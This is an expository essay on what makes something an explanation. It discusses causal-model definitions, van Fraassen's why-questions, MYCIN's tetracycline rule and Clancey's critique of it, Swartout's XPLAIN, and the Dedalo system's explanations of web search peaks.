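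*Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (McAreavey and Liu, 2023) compares the versions on standard examples. In one, either lightning or a dropped match is enough to start a forest fire, and the hearer can't rule out any possibility, including that there was no fire. The original definition gives no explanation, because clause 1 fails. The revised one accepts the lightning and the match.

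They also describe a third definition, by Borner, who objects that the revised one is inconsistent because it sometimes omits what the hearer already believes and sometimes what she could deduce. Borner's definition lets facts the hearer already knows complete an explanation without being part of it. This fits the second hearer in the Johansson example, because the job she already knew about and the link she has just learned of are together sufficient for the illness.

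Mathematical facts cause a separate difficulty. They are true in every causal model, so every hearer counts as already knowing them, and they can't be part of an explanation. The mother with 23 strawberries could not cite the fact that 3 doesn't divide 23. *Explanations of Mathematical Statements* (Halpern, 2025) avoids this problem by using "impossible possible worlds", which allow for a hearer who doesn't know all of mathematics.

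Harding and colleagues model a conversation instead of stipulating clauses about novelty and brevity. The speaker chooses the message that will most help the listener to act, after subtracting the effort of producing and understanding it. The more an explanation improves the results of what the listener does next, the better it is. For a man who still works at Johansson's factory, the link between asbestos and cancer would be a very good explanation.

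### Why he and not his colleague?

The hearer's question matters as well as her knowledge. "An explanation is an answer to a why-question", writes van Fraassen (1980), in *Pragmatics of Explanation*, and he analyses such a question into three parts:

- The topic is the fact in question, for example that Johansson fell ill.
- The contrast class is the topic together with the alternatives that the questioner has in mind, for example that his colleague fell ill.
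- The relevance relation determines what sort of reason would count as an answer, such as a cause, a motive or a function.

An answer then has the form "the topic, in contrast to the alternatives, because A". It requires the topic and A to be true, the alternatives to be false, and A to stand in the relevance relation to the question.

Suppose that the colleague did the same job for as many years, and that neither man smoked. Both have J = 1, L = 1 and S = 0, so our model predicts cancer for both. The colleague is healthy, so the model must leave something out. Perhaps he wore a mask. If M is 1 for a man who wore one, the last equation becomes

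C = max(J × L × (1 − M), S).

Johansson fell ill and his colleague didn't because Johansson wore no mask. His job explains why he fell ill and his brother, a schoolteacher, didn't. The lack of a mask can't explain that, because the brother didn't wear one either. McAreavey and Liu discuss a definition by Miller that adds this kind of contrast to Halpern and Pearl's framework. Under this definition, the answer is a pair, and every variable in it must have one value for the fact and a different value for the alternative, or "foil".

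Some questions of this kind may have no answer. Paresis, a brain disease, develops only in people who have had syphilis for a long time, and only in a few of them. In Michael Scriven's version of the example, nobody knows of any other relevant factor. Syphilis then explains why a patient has paresis when his healthy brother doesn't, but not why he has it when another man with syphilis doesn't.

### Can anything be relevant?

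Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen puts no restriction on the relevance relation. Someone could pick any true statement, such as "Johansson was born on a Tuesday", and define a relation that makes it relevant to the question of why Johansson fell ill and his colleague did not. On van Fraassen's account, Johansson's being born on a Tuesday would then explain why he, rather than his colleague, fell ill. Kitcher and Salmon's own example uses the position of the planets at John F. Kennedy's birth to explain the date of his death.

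Van Fraassen grades answers, partly by how strongly they favour the topic over its alternatives given the background knowledge. Being born on a Tuesday would get a very low grade, but it would still be an answer. He can also reply that in science the accepted theories determine what is relevant, and no accepted theory connects weekdays with tumours. This reply works, but it means that the theories, not the questioner, restrict what counts as relevant.

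The same issue affects his treatment of the flagpole. In his story, a nobleman has a tower built just high enough for its shadow to reach a particular terrace. The nobleman's wish for a shadow came before the tower and influenced its height, though the shadow itself appears to explain the height. Kitcher and Salmon could accept the story and still deny that it explains why an ordinary flagpole's shadow doesn't explain the flagpole's height.

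In *Explanation from Specification*, Naik and Turán (2020) design explanations for machine-learning programs and let the user choose the relation. A chemist might want to know which part of a molecule led a program to classify it as it did, and the designer would then write software that finds such parts. They acknowledge that this moves part of the problem to the user. The chemist gets the sort of answer she asked for, but she could have asked for an unhelpful sort.

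*What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) rejects the underlying view that the truth of an explanation depends on a relevance relation and a contrast supplied by the conversation, calling it "enticing" but flawed. A less drastic response is to keep van Fraassen's topic and contrast class but require the relevance relation to be causal, at least when the question is about an illness. The questioner can then still choose whom to compare Johansson with, but his birthday can't explain his cancer, because it didn't cause it.

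### Three things called context

One of the four components of an explanation is context, meaning the circumstances of the event. In Johansson's case, these include the dust in the factory, the missing mask and the length of his employment. A change in any of them might have kept him healthy.

In a causal model, a context is an assignment of values to the background variables, such as U1 = 1 and U2 = 0. The modeller decides what to leave in the background, and that choice can affect whether an event has an explanation. Halpern and Pearl imagine a television with sound but no picture. The hearer knows that the tube may be faulty, but also that the picture sometimes disappears for unknown reasons. If the modeller leaves those reasons in the background, the blank screen may have no explanation. If she adds a variable for them inside the model, that variable can explain the blank screen, even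 though nobody has learned anything new about the cause. Halpern and Pearl compare this to introducing gods to explain mysterious events, or naming a cluster of symptoms and then citing the name as an explanation.

Many writers also use "context" for the hearer's knowledge and her question, which affect what we should tell her but have no effect on Johansson's lungs. This use is easy to confuse with the previous one because Halpern and Pearl's definition represents the hearer's knowledge as a set of contexts in the causal-model sense.

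Leue and colleagues draw a related distinction between the context of the explanandum and the context of the explanation. In their example, Bob fails to get a coffee from a smart coffee machine, and a notification about it reaches him later through an app. (In work on knowledge graphs, the word can also refer to a path that connects two items.)

### Does an explanation depend on who asks?

Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, argue that explanation is epistemic, meaning that it depends on what somebody knows and wants to know. They ask why a car is red. The reasons may be that it reflects light of a certain wavelength, that somebody painted it red, and that the dealer had no other colour, but the first explains nothing to a person who doesn't know what a wavelength is. Besold and Uckelman consider a reason a practical explanation if it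 is relevant to the purpose of the question, lets the hearer act in a more informed way, and is at least approximately true.

Their opponents are realists, who hold that one thing explains another whether or not anyone asks. Robert Nozick treated explanation as a relation among truths that holds even if nobody has found it, and that runs in only one direction. Besold and Uckelman reply with the axiom of choice and Zorn's lemma, two statements in set theory that mathematicians can prove from each other. They suggest that which one explains the other depends partly on which one a student learned first. That may be right about set theory, but it is little help with Johansson, because his cancer did not cause him to work in the factory.

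In 1976, the philosopher D. H. Mellor gave a realist account of a similar case, in which a man's heavy smoking explains his lung cancer because it raises his chance of getting it. Mellor held that chances depend on how things are, not on what anyone knows. On a view like this, conventions of conversation only obscure the explanation. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), the longer version of Harding and colleagues' paper, quotes a comparison with an astronomer who studies atmospheric distortion to see the stars more clearly.

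Once the first hearer learns about Johansson's job, then under clause 4 the job no longer explains his illness to her. Realists have a good argument against this, since it would be strange to say that asbestos has stopped explaining the illness. Halpern and Pearl answer that "Aha! That explains it" refers to what she knew before the discovery. Under the revised definition, she can still call the job an explanation, though a trivial one.

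The more serious disagreement is about truth. Besold and Uckelman accept that Thor's hammer could once have explained thunder to somebody, because it answered the question and suggested something to do, such as making a sacrifice. They call it a poor explanation because it is so far from the truth, but they leave open how close to the truth an explanation must be.

Halpern and Pearl's definition needs a safeguard here too. A hearer might be convinced that the ink in Johansson's trade magazine causes cancer. The ink is then a cause in every possibility she considers, so his subscription can satisfy all four clauses. To exclude this, Halpern and Pearl suggest an optional requirement that the actual situation be among the possibilities the hearer considers. Any true explanans that satisfies clause 2 must then be a cause in the actual world, whoever is asking. With that requirement, realists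 are right about clause 2, and Besold and Uckelman are right about clauses 1 and 4.

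## MYCIN's tetracycline rule and the reason it left out

A doctor can supply a missing theory, such as the link between asbestos and Mr Johansson's cancer, but a computer program can do so only if somebody has put the theory into it. MYCIN, one of the first expert systems, lacked most of the theory. Researchers at Stanford built it in the 1970s to diagnose certain infectious diseases and recommend antibiotics. It had about 500 rules, according to *Enhancing Academic Advisement with Case-Based Reasoning* (2026), and greatly influenced later research, although physicians never used it routinely.

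One of MYCIN's rules reads: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." MYCIN could apply and display this rule, but it contained nothing about why the rule was right.

### What a doctor saw after typing WHY

William Clancey, a computer scientist, joined the project in 1975. A rule that Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System*, discusses at length concerns meningitis in patients who take steroids. In slightly different words, it is:

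```
Rule 543
IF    the infection to treat is meningitis
AND   there is only circumstantial evidence
AND   the meningitis is bacterial
AND   the patient takes corticosteroids
THEN  the cause may be E. coli (0.4),
      Klebsiella pneumoniae (0.2)
      or Pseudomonas aeruginosa (0.1)
```

The evidence is circumstantial when it doesn't come from direct laboratory observation of the organism. The numbers are certainty factors, and a factor of 1 means the conclusion is definite. Clancey (1983) explains in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the factors in MYCIN's causal rules generally mix probability with a judgement of how important it is to consider a diagnosis when choosing treatment, so 0.4 is not necessarily the share of such patients who have E. coli.

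MYCIN used backward chaining, starting from a goal and working back to the facts it needed. If the goal was to identify the organism, the program could use Rule 543, and each condition in the rule became a new goal. It settled some goals with further rules and others by displaying a question to the doctor.

In Clancey's example, the patient is J. Smith, and question 23 is whether Smith is a compromised host, meaning a person with weakened defences against infection. Before answering, the doctor types WHY three times:

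1. The first reply is Rule 343. If Smith is not a compromised host, then Smith is definitely not immunosuppressed.
2. The second is Rule 395. If Smith is not immunosuppressed, then Smith has definitely not received corticosteroids.
3. The third is Rule 543, with a note that its first three conditions already hold and only the steroids remain to be settled.

The doctor then answers NO. From Rules 343 and 395, the program concludes that Smith has not received steroids, so Rule 543 doesn't apply. After the consultation, the doctor can ask how the program reached that conclusion, and the reply cites Rule 395 and question 23.

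*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how the program produced these replies. It stored each consultation as a tree of goals. Under each goal it recorded any question to the doctor, the rules it had tried, and the reason for any failure. The program answered WHY by moving up the tree to the goal that the current question served, and HOW by moving down to whatever had settled a goal. In one consultation, a doctor asks how the program established the result of a Gram stain, a test that sorts bacteria by how they take up a dye. The program replies that the doctor supplied the result in answer to question 11. Turning rules into English was easy because the programmers had built every rule from a library of 60 standard pieces, each with its own sentence pattern.

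These displays are faithful because they come from the same rules and records that produced the question. They explain why the program asked question 23, but not why E. coli should be more likely in a patient who takes steroids. Randall Davis, who developed the explanation facility, pointed out in 1976 that MYCIN lacked the knowledge to deal with any other meaning of "why". *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) describes the same gap in first-generation expert systems generally. These systems paraphrased their rules, and early ones failed to win over expert users, who did not understand the reasoning behind the advice.

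The rules in the three replies also run in different causal directions. Steroids suppress the immune system, but rules 343 and 395 go from effect to cause, taking strong defences as evidence of the absence of steroids. That inference is sound, but it is like working out a flagpole's height from its shadow. Rule 543 goes from cause to effect. MYCIN displayed all three in the same if-then form, so a reader who didn't already know the medicine could not tell which of them gave a cause.

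### Why young children shouldn't take tetracycline

A few months after joining the project, Clancey wrote an essay called "Why is the Tetracycline rule so difficult to understand?" As Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls, he knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct. He later filled in the missing steps roughly as follows:

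```
a young child takes tetracycline
  → the drug binds to calcium in growing bone (chelation)
  → the teeth discolour
  → the body has changed in an undesirable way
  → don't give the drug
```

In this example, the patient's age (the explanans) explains the advice not to prescribe tetracycline (the explanandum). The theory connecting them has two parts, neither of which MYCIN had. They are the chemistry that links the drug to discoloured teeth and the judgement that discoloured teeth are bad enough to avoid. Without that judgement, nothing would follow about what to prescribe.

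*Doxycycline for Malaria Chemoprophylaxis and Treatment* explains that tetracyclines form a complex with calcium orthophosphate, which becomes part of bones and teeth as they harden. Teeth don't exchange calcium after that, so the stain is permanent. Clancey describes the stain as black, but other writers mention yellow. By the age of eight, dentine and enamel have formed on almost all teeth except the wisdom teeth, which is why the rule uses that age.

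With this theory, we can also answer "what if?" questions that the rule doesn't cover, such as what happens if the mother takes tetracycline during pregnancy. Permanent teeth only begin to harden three or four months after birth, according to *Revisiting doxycycline in pregnancy and early childhood*, so the drug stains only the milk teeth, and the stains are gone once those teeth fall out.

Doxycycline, a related drug that dates from 1967, binds less strongly to calcium than tetracycline does. *The end of a dogma* describes how it got the same warning as the older tetracyclines. In several early studies, short courses of tetracycline had stained the teeth of between 23% and 92% of the babies or children who took it. But *Risk of Permanent Dental Staining Following Exposure to Newer-Generation Tetracycline Derivatives*, a systematic review, found a negligible risk from short courses of doxycycline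 in children under eight. The review had only four studies of doxycycline, and one of them reported two cases that parents had described by telephone and no clinician had confirmed. Weaker binding gave researchers a reason to check whether doxycycline was safe, though it would not have been enough to show that it was.

In a more urgent example from Clancey, a child has an infection that might be fatal. A doctor who knows that the rule against tetracycline only protects the child's teeth can deliberately break it, but MYCIN had no basis for making an exception.

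He also recalls an outbreak of *Coccidioides* meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area that seemed to break all the rules. People were normally exposed to the organism by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley, but newspapers reported that freak winds had carried it to the Bay Area. The disease itself worked as usual, so a physician who understood it could make sense of the outbreak, while a program with a rule about travel could not.

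### Strategy, structure and support

Clancey began to analyse the rules because of a teaching program, GUIDON, that used them to tutor medical students. He and his colleagues had assumed that the rules would make good teaching material, and they were surprised at how little MYCIN's explanations could do for a student. In his analysis, a student needs three kinds of knowledge in addition to the rules themselves:

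- **Strategy** is the plan for deciding what to consider next. For the steroid rule, the plan is to look for factors that widen the range of possible diagnoses.
- **Structure** is the classification that connects the plan with particular rules. A patient on steroids is one type of compromised host, and E. coli belongs to the gram-negative rods, which are unusual causes of bacterial meningitis.
- **Support** is the reason a rule is right. Steroids impair the immune response, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection.

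Some of MYCIN's strategy was in the rules but hard to recognise. Rule 535, about alcoholism, has five conditions: the infection is meningitis, the evidence is circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. Only the last is evidence about the organism. The first three determine when the program considers the rule, and the age condition was included because the rule's writers assumed that children aren't alcoholics. A student who saw all five in a list might well conclude that being over 17 increases the risk of certain kinds of meningitis.

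Other parts of MYCIN's behaviour had no medical reason. If a student asked why the program considered alcoholism before steroids, the correct answer would be that the alcoholism rule had a lower number (535) than the steroid rule (543).

Support depends on the kind of rule. Clancey found four kinds of justification:

| Justification | Example of a rule | What the rule rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | A gram-negative, anaerobic rod may be *Bacteroides* (0.6) | Properties of a class of organisms |
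| Cause | No tetracycline before the age of 8 | A process in the body |
| World fact | A male patient is not pregnant | Common knowledge |
| Domain fact | A drug taken by mouth and poorly absorbed was not administered adequately | The definition of "adequately" |

Clancey thinks it is reasonable to explain a definition, a property or a fact about the world by saying that is how things are. Nobody needs the physiology to accept the rule about male patients, and that rule is enough to make John Jones's contraceptive pills irrelevant. Causal rules need much more explanation, and Clancey grades them with a scheme from Peter Szolovits and Stephen Pauker. An empirical association is a correlation whose underlying process nobody understands. For a complication, we know which thing causes the other but not under what conditions. For a mechanism, we have a good model of the process.

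Most of MYCIN's causal rules were complications, meaning that the direction of cause was known but not the exact conditions that produce the effect. The steroid rule seems to be one, since steroids clearly come before the infection, but the rule doesn't specify which patients on steroids will get meningitis. A rule's grade, or how well its causal process is understood, matters to anyone who wants to act on the rule, for instance by taking a patient off steroids. MYCIN had no way to record this grade. Clancey describes its rules as unlabeled links, and none of them stated that E. coli is a bacterium.

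Each step in the tetracycline explanation can be explained by further steps, which soon reach the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey observes that most people are satisfied much earlier, once an explanation connects with a pattern they already know, such as "this drug does something undesirable to the body". For rules about infections, the familiar pattern is that an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. A demonstration program restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in this sequence. For alcoholism, it explained that alcoholics may breathe in secretions that carry organisms from the mouth and throat to the lungs, and that their defences are weaker.

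An explanation that follows a familiar pattern can also satisfy people when it is false. Medical students have long learned that bacteria eat glucose, which helps them remember that a low glucose level in the fluid around the brain and spine is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have discredited this explanation, but Clancey thinks it is still a useful mnemonic. Hempel and Oppenheim would not count it as an explanation, because they require the premises to be true.

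### Did the experts ever know the reasons?

Programmers often call rules like MYCIN's "compiled" knowledge, implying that experts once reasoned through all the steps and then left out the ones they no longer needed. Clancey doubts that this usually happened. When he and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they very often couldn't. Others gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't reciting steps they normally went through. He thinks the rules are reasoning habits that evolved to handle ordinary cases, and that some experts may never have learned the causal model behind them.

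This evidence is informal, and it doesn't rule out the other view. A physician who learned about chelation as a student and hadn't needed it for twenty years would also answer slowly. Szolovits and Pauker describe experts in roughly this way, as people who, through practice, have stopped reasoning from the first principles that students rely on.

Experts also have good reason not to think through the causes each time, because many of the steps can't be observed. A doctor usually makes the diagnosis first and infers from it how the bacterium got into the body. Clancey found that physicians use causal knowledge mainly to check a finished diagnosis or to make sense of a surprise. For example, *Streptococcus viridans* normally lives in the mouth, so if it turns up in the heart, the doctor will want to know whether the patient has been to the dentist.

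If Clancey is right, even the person who wrote a rule may be unable to explain it. If the author once knew the reason, an interviewer with enough patience could recover it. Otherwise, it has to come from another source. The medical literature contained the reason for the tetracycline rule, but an empirical association may have no known explanation yet.

### How XPLAIN justified a question about potassium

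William Swartout, then at MIT, tried to keep the reasons from getting lost. He worked with the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that recommended doses of the heart drug digitalis. Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but a helpful dose is only slightly smaller than a poisonous one, and some patients are more sensitive to it than others.

In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows try the program and say their questions aloud. One asked how it had calculated a target that seemed low, and the program could have shown the calculation. Another asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout had to answer that himself, explaining that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) reports that the program could not have given this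 explanation.

The old program produced its explanations by translating its own code into English. The section on calcium, for instance, became a statement that if the level in the blood was above 10, the program set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 and added high calcium to a list of reasons. This describes what the program does but doesn't justify it. In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) uses "justify" to mean showing why the program's actions are reasonable, given the principles of the field. The programmer needed those principles to write the code, but the code runs without them. Swartout compares this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

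His solution was XPLAIN, a system that writes the advisory program itself and keeps a record of how it did so. It has five parts:

- The domain model contains causal facts of the kind found in textbooks.
- The domain principles are general methods for deciding what to do. Swartout compares them to what medical students learn on the wards, after two years in class.
- The writer is an automatic programmer that uses the model and the principles to produce the code.
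- The refinement structure is the record, a tree in which each goal branches into more specific ones.
- The English generator turns parts of this record into sentences.

Suppose that the finished program requests the level of potassium in the patient's blood, and the doctor types "why?". The answer depends on work that XPLAIN did long before the consultation:

1. The writer began with the goal of administering digitalis and divided it into smaller goals. One of these was to anticipate poisoning.
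2. It found a domain principle for that goal. The principle includes a pattern, in which some finding causes a dangerous change in the patient and the drug causes the same change.
3. It searched the domain model for this pattern. In the model, low potassium increases the heart's automaticity, which is the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. This can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat. Digitalis increases automaticity too, so low potassium fits the pattern. High calcium also fits, for the same reason.
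4. The principle includes a method as well: reduce the dose if the finding is present, and otherwise maintain it. The writer filled in "low potassium" and "digitalis".
5. It put the result in the tree under the goal of anticipating poisoning, and went on dividing goals until it reached simple operations such as addition.
6. When the doctor types "why?", the generator locates the current step in the tree. It takes the first sentence of its answer from the goal above, the next two from the causal links that fitted the pattern, and the last from the method.

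The doctor therefore learns that the program is accounting for the risk of poisoning, that low potassium and digitalis can disturb the heart in the same way, and that the program will reduce the dose if the potassium is low. A MYCIN-style display would have contained little more than the rule from step 4. If the doctor then asks why the program needs the calcium level, it gives a shorter answer that mentions the similarity to potassium.

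The explanation now has all four components. The dose reduction is the explanandum, the low potassium is the explanans, and the patient's treatment with digitalis is part of the context. The theory consists of the causal links and the principle that patients who are more sensitive to a drug should get less of it. Swartout supplied the theory from medical knowledge, and the automatic programmer connected it to the code.

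Having to state the theory also exposed a confusion in the old advisor, which had treated an underactive thyroid and old age as sensitivities, like low potassium. Swartout concluded that these conditions instead tend to impair the kidneys, so the drug leaves the body more slowly and the patient may still need a smaller dose.

XPLAIN could not justify the causal links themselves. The part of the model that Swartout shows has only an arrow from low potassium to increased automaticity, so a doctor could not learn from it why one causes the other. If somebody had entered a false link, the system would have written code based on it and justified the code just as fluently. The record keeps the justification faithful to the program, but whether the justification is true depends on whoever wrote the model.

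### The cost of writing the theory down

Swartout expected automatic programming to be too difficult, so he planned to build the records by hand. He came to think that the main difficulty was representing the knowledge. Once he had done that well enough to produce good explanations, getting the system to write the program was not much harder. He suspected that this was true in general. The version of XPLAIN he described in 1981 covered only three of the factors that make patients more sensitive to digitalis.

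A much easier method is to attach a ready-made sentence to each rule. Adding "because it discolours the teeth" to the tetracycline rule would probably have satisfied most doctors. Swartout's main objection is that the sentence and the code can change independently. If a programmer extended the rule to another drug, the old sentence would still appear, whether or not it was true of that drug. The program also couldn't use the sentence to make an exception for a child whose life was in danger.

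Writing down the theory has some practical benefits beyond explanation. Most of the principles that XPLAIN used to anticipate sensitivity to digitalis would work for any drug if someone supplied a new domain model. Neches, Swartout and Moore argue in *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems* that unrecorded design decisions also make programs hard to maintain. When Clancey reorganised MYCIN's rules into NEOMYCIN, which stored its problem-solving strategy separately from its medical facts, just working out what the old rules were for took many hours with the people who had written them. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) reports that NEOMYCIN could then explain its strategy.

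Clancey concedes that MYCIN may have succeeded because its simple format, which left the theory out, made it easy to add knowledge at a time when hardly anyone had experience building expert systems. Having to supply strategy, structure and support with every rule would turn the expert into "a taxonomist of his or her own knowledge", and many experts would need a lot of help with that.

### Clancey's second thoughts

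In 1993, Clancey still thought his framework held up, but he had changed his mind about support. He had originally regarded a justification as an objective record of why a rule is correct. He now preferred to call it a design rationale, an account of why people built a model in a certain way, including what they found wrong with the previous version when they used it. He had also come to believe that people can find any number of arguments for or against a rule, depending on the circumstances.

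This came from a change in his view of what the rules were. In 1975, he had labelled his printout of them "What Mycin Knows". He later thought a more accurate label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know." The team had imagined that experts had knowledge stored in their heads and that the engineers' job was to transfer it to the program, which would pass it on to students. If he could start again, he wrote, he would give the students MYCIN and challenge them to find patients for whom it failed and explain why.

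The tetracycline rule supports his revised view in some ways. He quotes it with an age limit of seven in one place and eight in another, and some specialists recommend not giving doxycycline until age twelve, when most children have their adult teeth. Chemistry alone can't determine the right age, because somebody also has to decide how much staining matters and on which teeth. The warning about doxycycline supports his view even better, because a design rationale could have recorded that it was based on the side effects of other tetracyclines, and doctors would have known what evidence was missing.

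However, a record of decisions can't replace the theory. The record might show that MYCIN contained the tetracycline rule simply because it was printed on a drug label, but explaining why the drug discolours children's teeth requires facts about calcium, which would be the same if nobody had ever written the rule. Clancey is right that this explanation doesn't prove the rule correct in all circumstances, since a doctor may have to break it to save a child's life. But the doctor can only make that decision sensibly if she knows what the drug will do to the child's teeth.

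## Dedalo and the searches for Daniel Radcliffe

Swartout had to enter every causal link in XPLAIN's model by hand. By the 2010s, people had published much knowledge online in a form that programs could use, though mostly for purposes other than explanation. Much of it is in knowledge graphs, which store facts as labelled links between things, such as "Daniel Radcliffe portrays Harry Potter". DBpedia is a large knowledge graph extracted from Wikipedia. At the Open University, Ilaria Tiddi, Mathieu d'Aquin and Enrico Motta developed Dedalo, a program that searches such graphs for explanations of patterns in data.

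One of these patterns comes from Google Trends, which shows how often people search for a term. Searches for the actor Daniel Radcliffe peak in certain weeks. Anyone who knows his career would guess that a Harry Potter film came out in those weeks, but Dedalo has to infer this from the graph.

### What the peak weeks have in common

Tiddi, d’Aquin and Motta (2014), in *Dedalo*, took their method from inductive logic programming. A program of this kind receives positive and negative examples and looks for a rule that covers as many of the positive ones and as few of the negative ones as possible. For Radcliffe, the positive examples are the peak weeks and the negative ones are all the other weeks. The search then goes as follows:

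1. The starting data link each week to events that DBpedia dates to that week.
2. Dedalo looks up these events and follows their links, for instance from an event to its topic and from there to a broader topic.
3. When a chain of links takes several weeks to the same end point, the chain and the end point become a candidate explanation, such as "weeks with an event whose topic falls under Harry Potter".
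4. Dedalo scores the new candidates, chooses a chain to extend, and repeats the process.

Loading every available graph would be impractical, as Tiddi, d’Aquin and Motta, in *Data Patterns Explained with Linked Data*, point out, so Dedalo fetches facts only as it reaches them. This makes the choice of chain in step 4 important. Dedalo prefers chains with high entropy, a measure of how varied their end points are:

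H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of items that the chain takes to end point i. Suppose the items are researchers who all belong to one institute. The link "member of" takes all of them to the same place, so its entropy is zero and it can't help to explain why some of them form a group. The link "interested in" takes them to several places. In tests on researchers, papers and library loans, entropy generally led to good candidates faster than six other ways of choosing.

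The score for the candidates is usually an F-measure, which combines two fractions. Precision, P, is the share of the candidate's weeks that are peak weeks. Recall, R, is the share of all peak weeks that the candidate covers. The F-measure is their harmonic mean:

F = 2PR / (P + R).

Here are some invented figures for 500 weeks, ten of them peak weeks:

| Candidate | Weeks covered | Peak weeks covered | P | R | F |
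|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Harry Potter event | 12 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| The Under-20 football World Cup | 8 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Any event at all | 500 | 10 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The last candidate covers every peak but is useless because it also covers everything else. The World Cup does fairly well because some tournaments have coincided with the films. In July 2007, for example, the fifth film opened while the tournament was on in Canada.

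Tiddi (2016), in *Explaining Data Patterns using Knowledge from the Web of Data*, reports that on the real data Dedalo had 233,700 candidates for Radcliffe after 20 rounds. The ordinary F-measure ranked the Harry Potter category outside the top hundred. A version that gave more weight to the highest peaks ranked it 18th, with a score of 0.35. With so many candidates, some are bound to match by chance. For "Dakar", which people search for because of the motor rally, the top candidates mostly mentioned the restaurant chain KFC. KFC sponsors the Big Bash, a cricket league whose season overlaps with the rally.

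Dedalo also can't explain a peak that occurs only once, because it looks for what several peaks have in common. It linked searches for "Italy" to the football World Cup, but not to the L'Aquila earthquake or the wreck of the cruise ship Costa Concordia, which participants in Tiddi's user study readily mentioned.

### A path from the actor to the film

An F-measure measures only how well two sets of weeks overlap. Dedalo's second stage therefore looks for a path in the graph between the search term and the candidate. It starts from both ends and follows links outwards until the two searches meet. Tiddi and colleagues report that they found a path from Radcliffe to Harry Potter, through his portrayal of the character, but none from Radcliffe to the Under-20 World Cup. They concluded that the correlation with the World Cup was spurious.

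When there are several paths, Dedalo chooses the best one with a formula that Tiddi obtained by genetic programming. She began with random formulas built from features such as how many links a thing has, and tested how closely each formula's ranking of paths matched that of human judges. Over many generations, the program was more likely to copy, combine and alter the formulas that matched better. The results favoured paths through specific things with detailed descriptions. A path through the United States, which has links to a vast number of things, does little to explain how a novel is related to a television series. In the later user study, the formula agreed perfectly with the judges on the paths for Radcliffe.

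The path search was less successful at removing coincidences. Before running it in that study, Tiddi filtered the candidates by how often they appeared on the same web pages as the search term, and kept the 50 closest for each term. This raised the score for the ranking of Radcliffe's candidates from 0.05 to 0.33, where 1 would mean perfect agreement with the users. But the filter is itself based on a correlation between words on web pages.

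The absence of a path is weak evidence too, because the search stopped after 30 cycles. A longer search might well connect Radcliffe with the Under-20 World Cup, since he was born in London, London is in England, and England has an under-20 team that has played in the tournament. Every link in that path is true, but the path doesn't explain why people search for him.

### E = (A, P, C, T)

Tiddi and her colleagues wanted to know what a program has to find for its output to count as an explanation and not just a correlation. They looked for a common structure in how philosophy, psychology, neuroscience, computer science, sociology and linguistics describe explanation. Their choice of disciplines followed a scheme for studying the mind that the psychologist Howard Gardner published in 1985, except that his list had artificial intelligence and anthropology instead of computer science and sociology.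 The researchers found a suitable formula in the work of Erik Maaløe, in which one event leads to another because of certain circumstances and a law.

This gave them E = (A, P, C, T), where A is the explanans (the antecedent event), P the explanandum (the posterior event), C the context and T the theory. They published the scheme as an ontology design pattern. In computer science, an ontology is a formal description of the kinds of things in a field and the relations between them, and a design pattern is a small, reusable piece of one.

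They filled in the scheme for an example from each discipline. Two of these are in the table, beside the Radcliffe case:

| | Radcliffe | Linguistics | Sociology |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A Harry Potter film comes out | "The" and "my" are both determiners | Jobs are becoming scarcer |
| P | Searches for Radcliffe peak | English doesn't allow "the my book" | Italians live with their parents until a later age |
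| C | Radcliffe plays Harry Potter | The English language | They can't manage to live on their own |
| T | Actors play in movies | Only one determiner is allowed | The rules of social and economic behaviour |

The linguistic example works well as an argument, because A, C and T together entail P. But A isn't an event, and it doesn't come before P in any ordinary sense. In the sociological example, T is only the name of a subject. It contains no rule that we could use to work out what would happen if jobs became more plentiful. C also looks more like a step in the process than a background circumstance, since the lack of jobs prevents people from living on their own.

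Neuroscience fits the scheme least well. According to the survey, explanations in that field need no law, but the scheme has a place for one, so Tiddi and her colleagues put experiments there. An experiment can be good evidence that one thing depends on another, but it isn't the principle that connects them. The common structure therefore comes partly from the survey and partly from the choice of Maaløe's formula.

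### The theory that Dedalo leaves out

Dedalo's first stage finds A and its second stage finds C, but no stage finds T. Tiddi and her colleagues acknowledge that users have to infer for themselves that Radcliffe is an actor, that "Harry Potter" is a movie, and that actors play in movies. This gap is much like the one in MYCIN, except that nearly everyone knows enough about Harry Potter to fill it.

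The theory they suggest is also incomplete. "Actors play in movies" connects Radcliffe with a film, but not with anybody's searches. We need an assumption like "people look up actors whose films have just come out" to make that connection. Tiddi mentions another such assumption in her thesis, that people search the web for what interests them.

She considers how a program might find such principles. An ontology might contain the general fact that television series can be based on novels, which would help explain why a new season of *Game of Thrones* leads people to search for the books. Assumptions about human behaviour might be in Cyc, a large collection of common-sense knowledge, but she thinks it would be naive to expect all such assumptions to be written down. Testing a theory would also require several patterns of the same type. She estimates that solving the problem could take several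 years of research.

### Complete explanations and correct ones

The 2015 paper is inconsistent about whether an explanation needs a theory. Its formal requirements for a complete explanation are at least one explanans, at least one explanandum, and a context that relates them. By that standard, "people search for Radcliffe because a Harry Potter film is out, and he plays Harry Potter" is complete. But its conclusion proposes a third component to supply the laws so that Dedalo's explanations can be considered complete.

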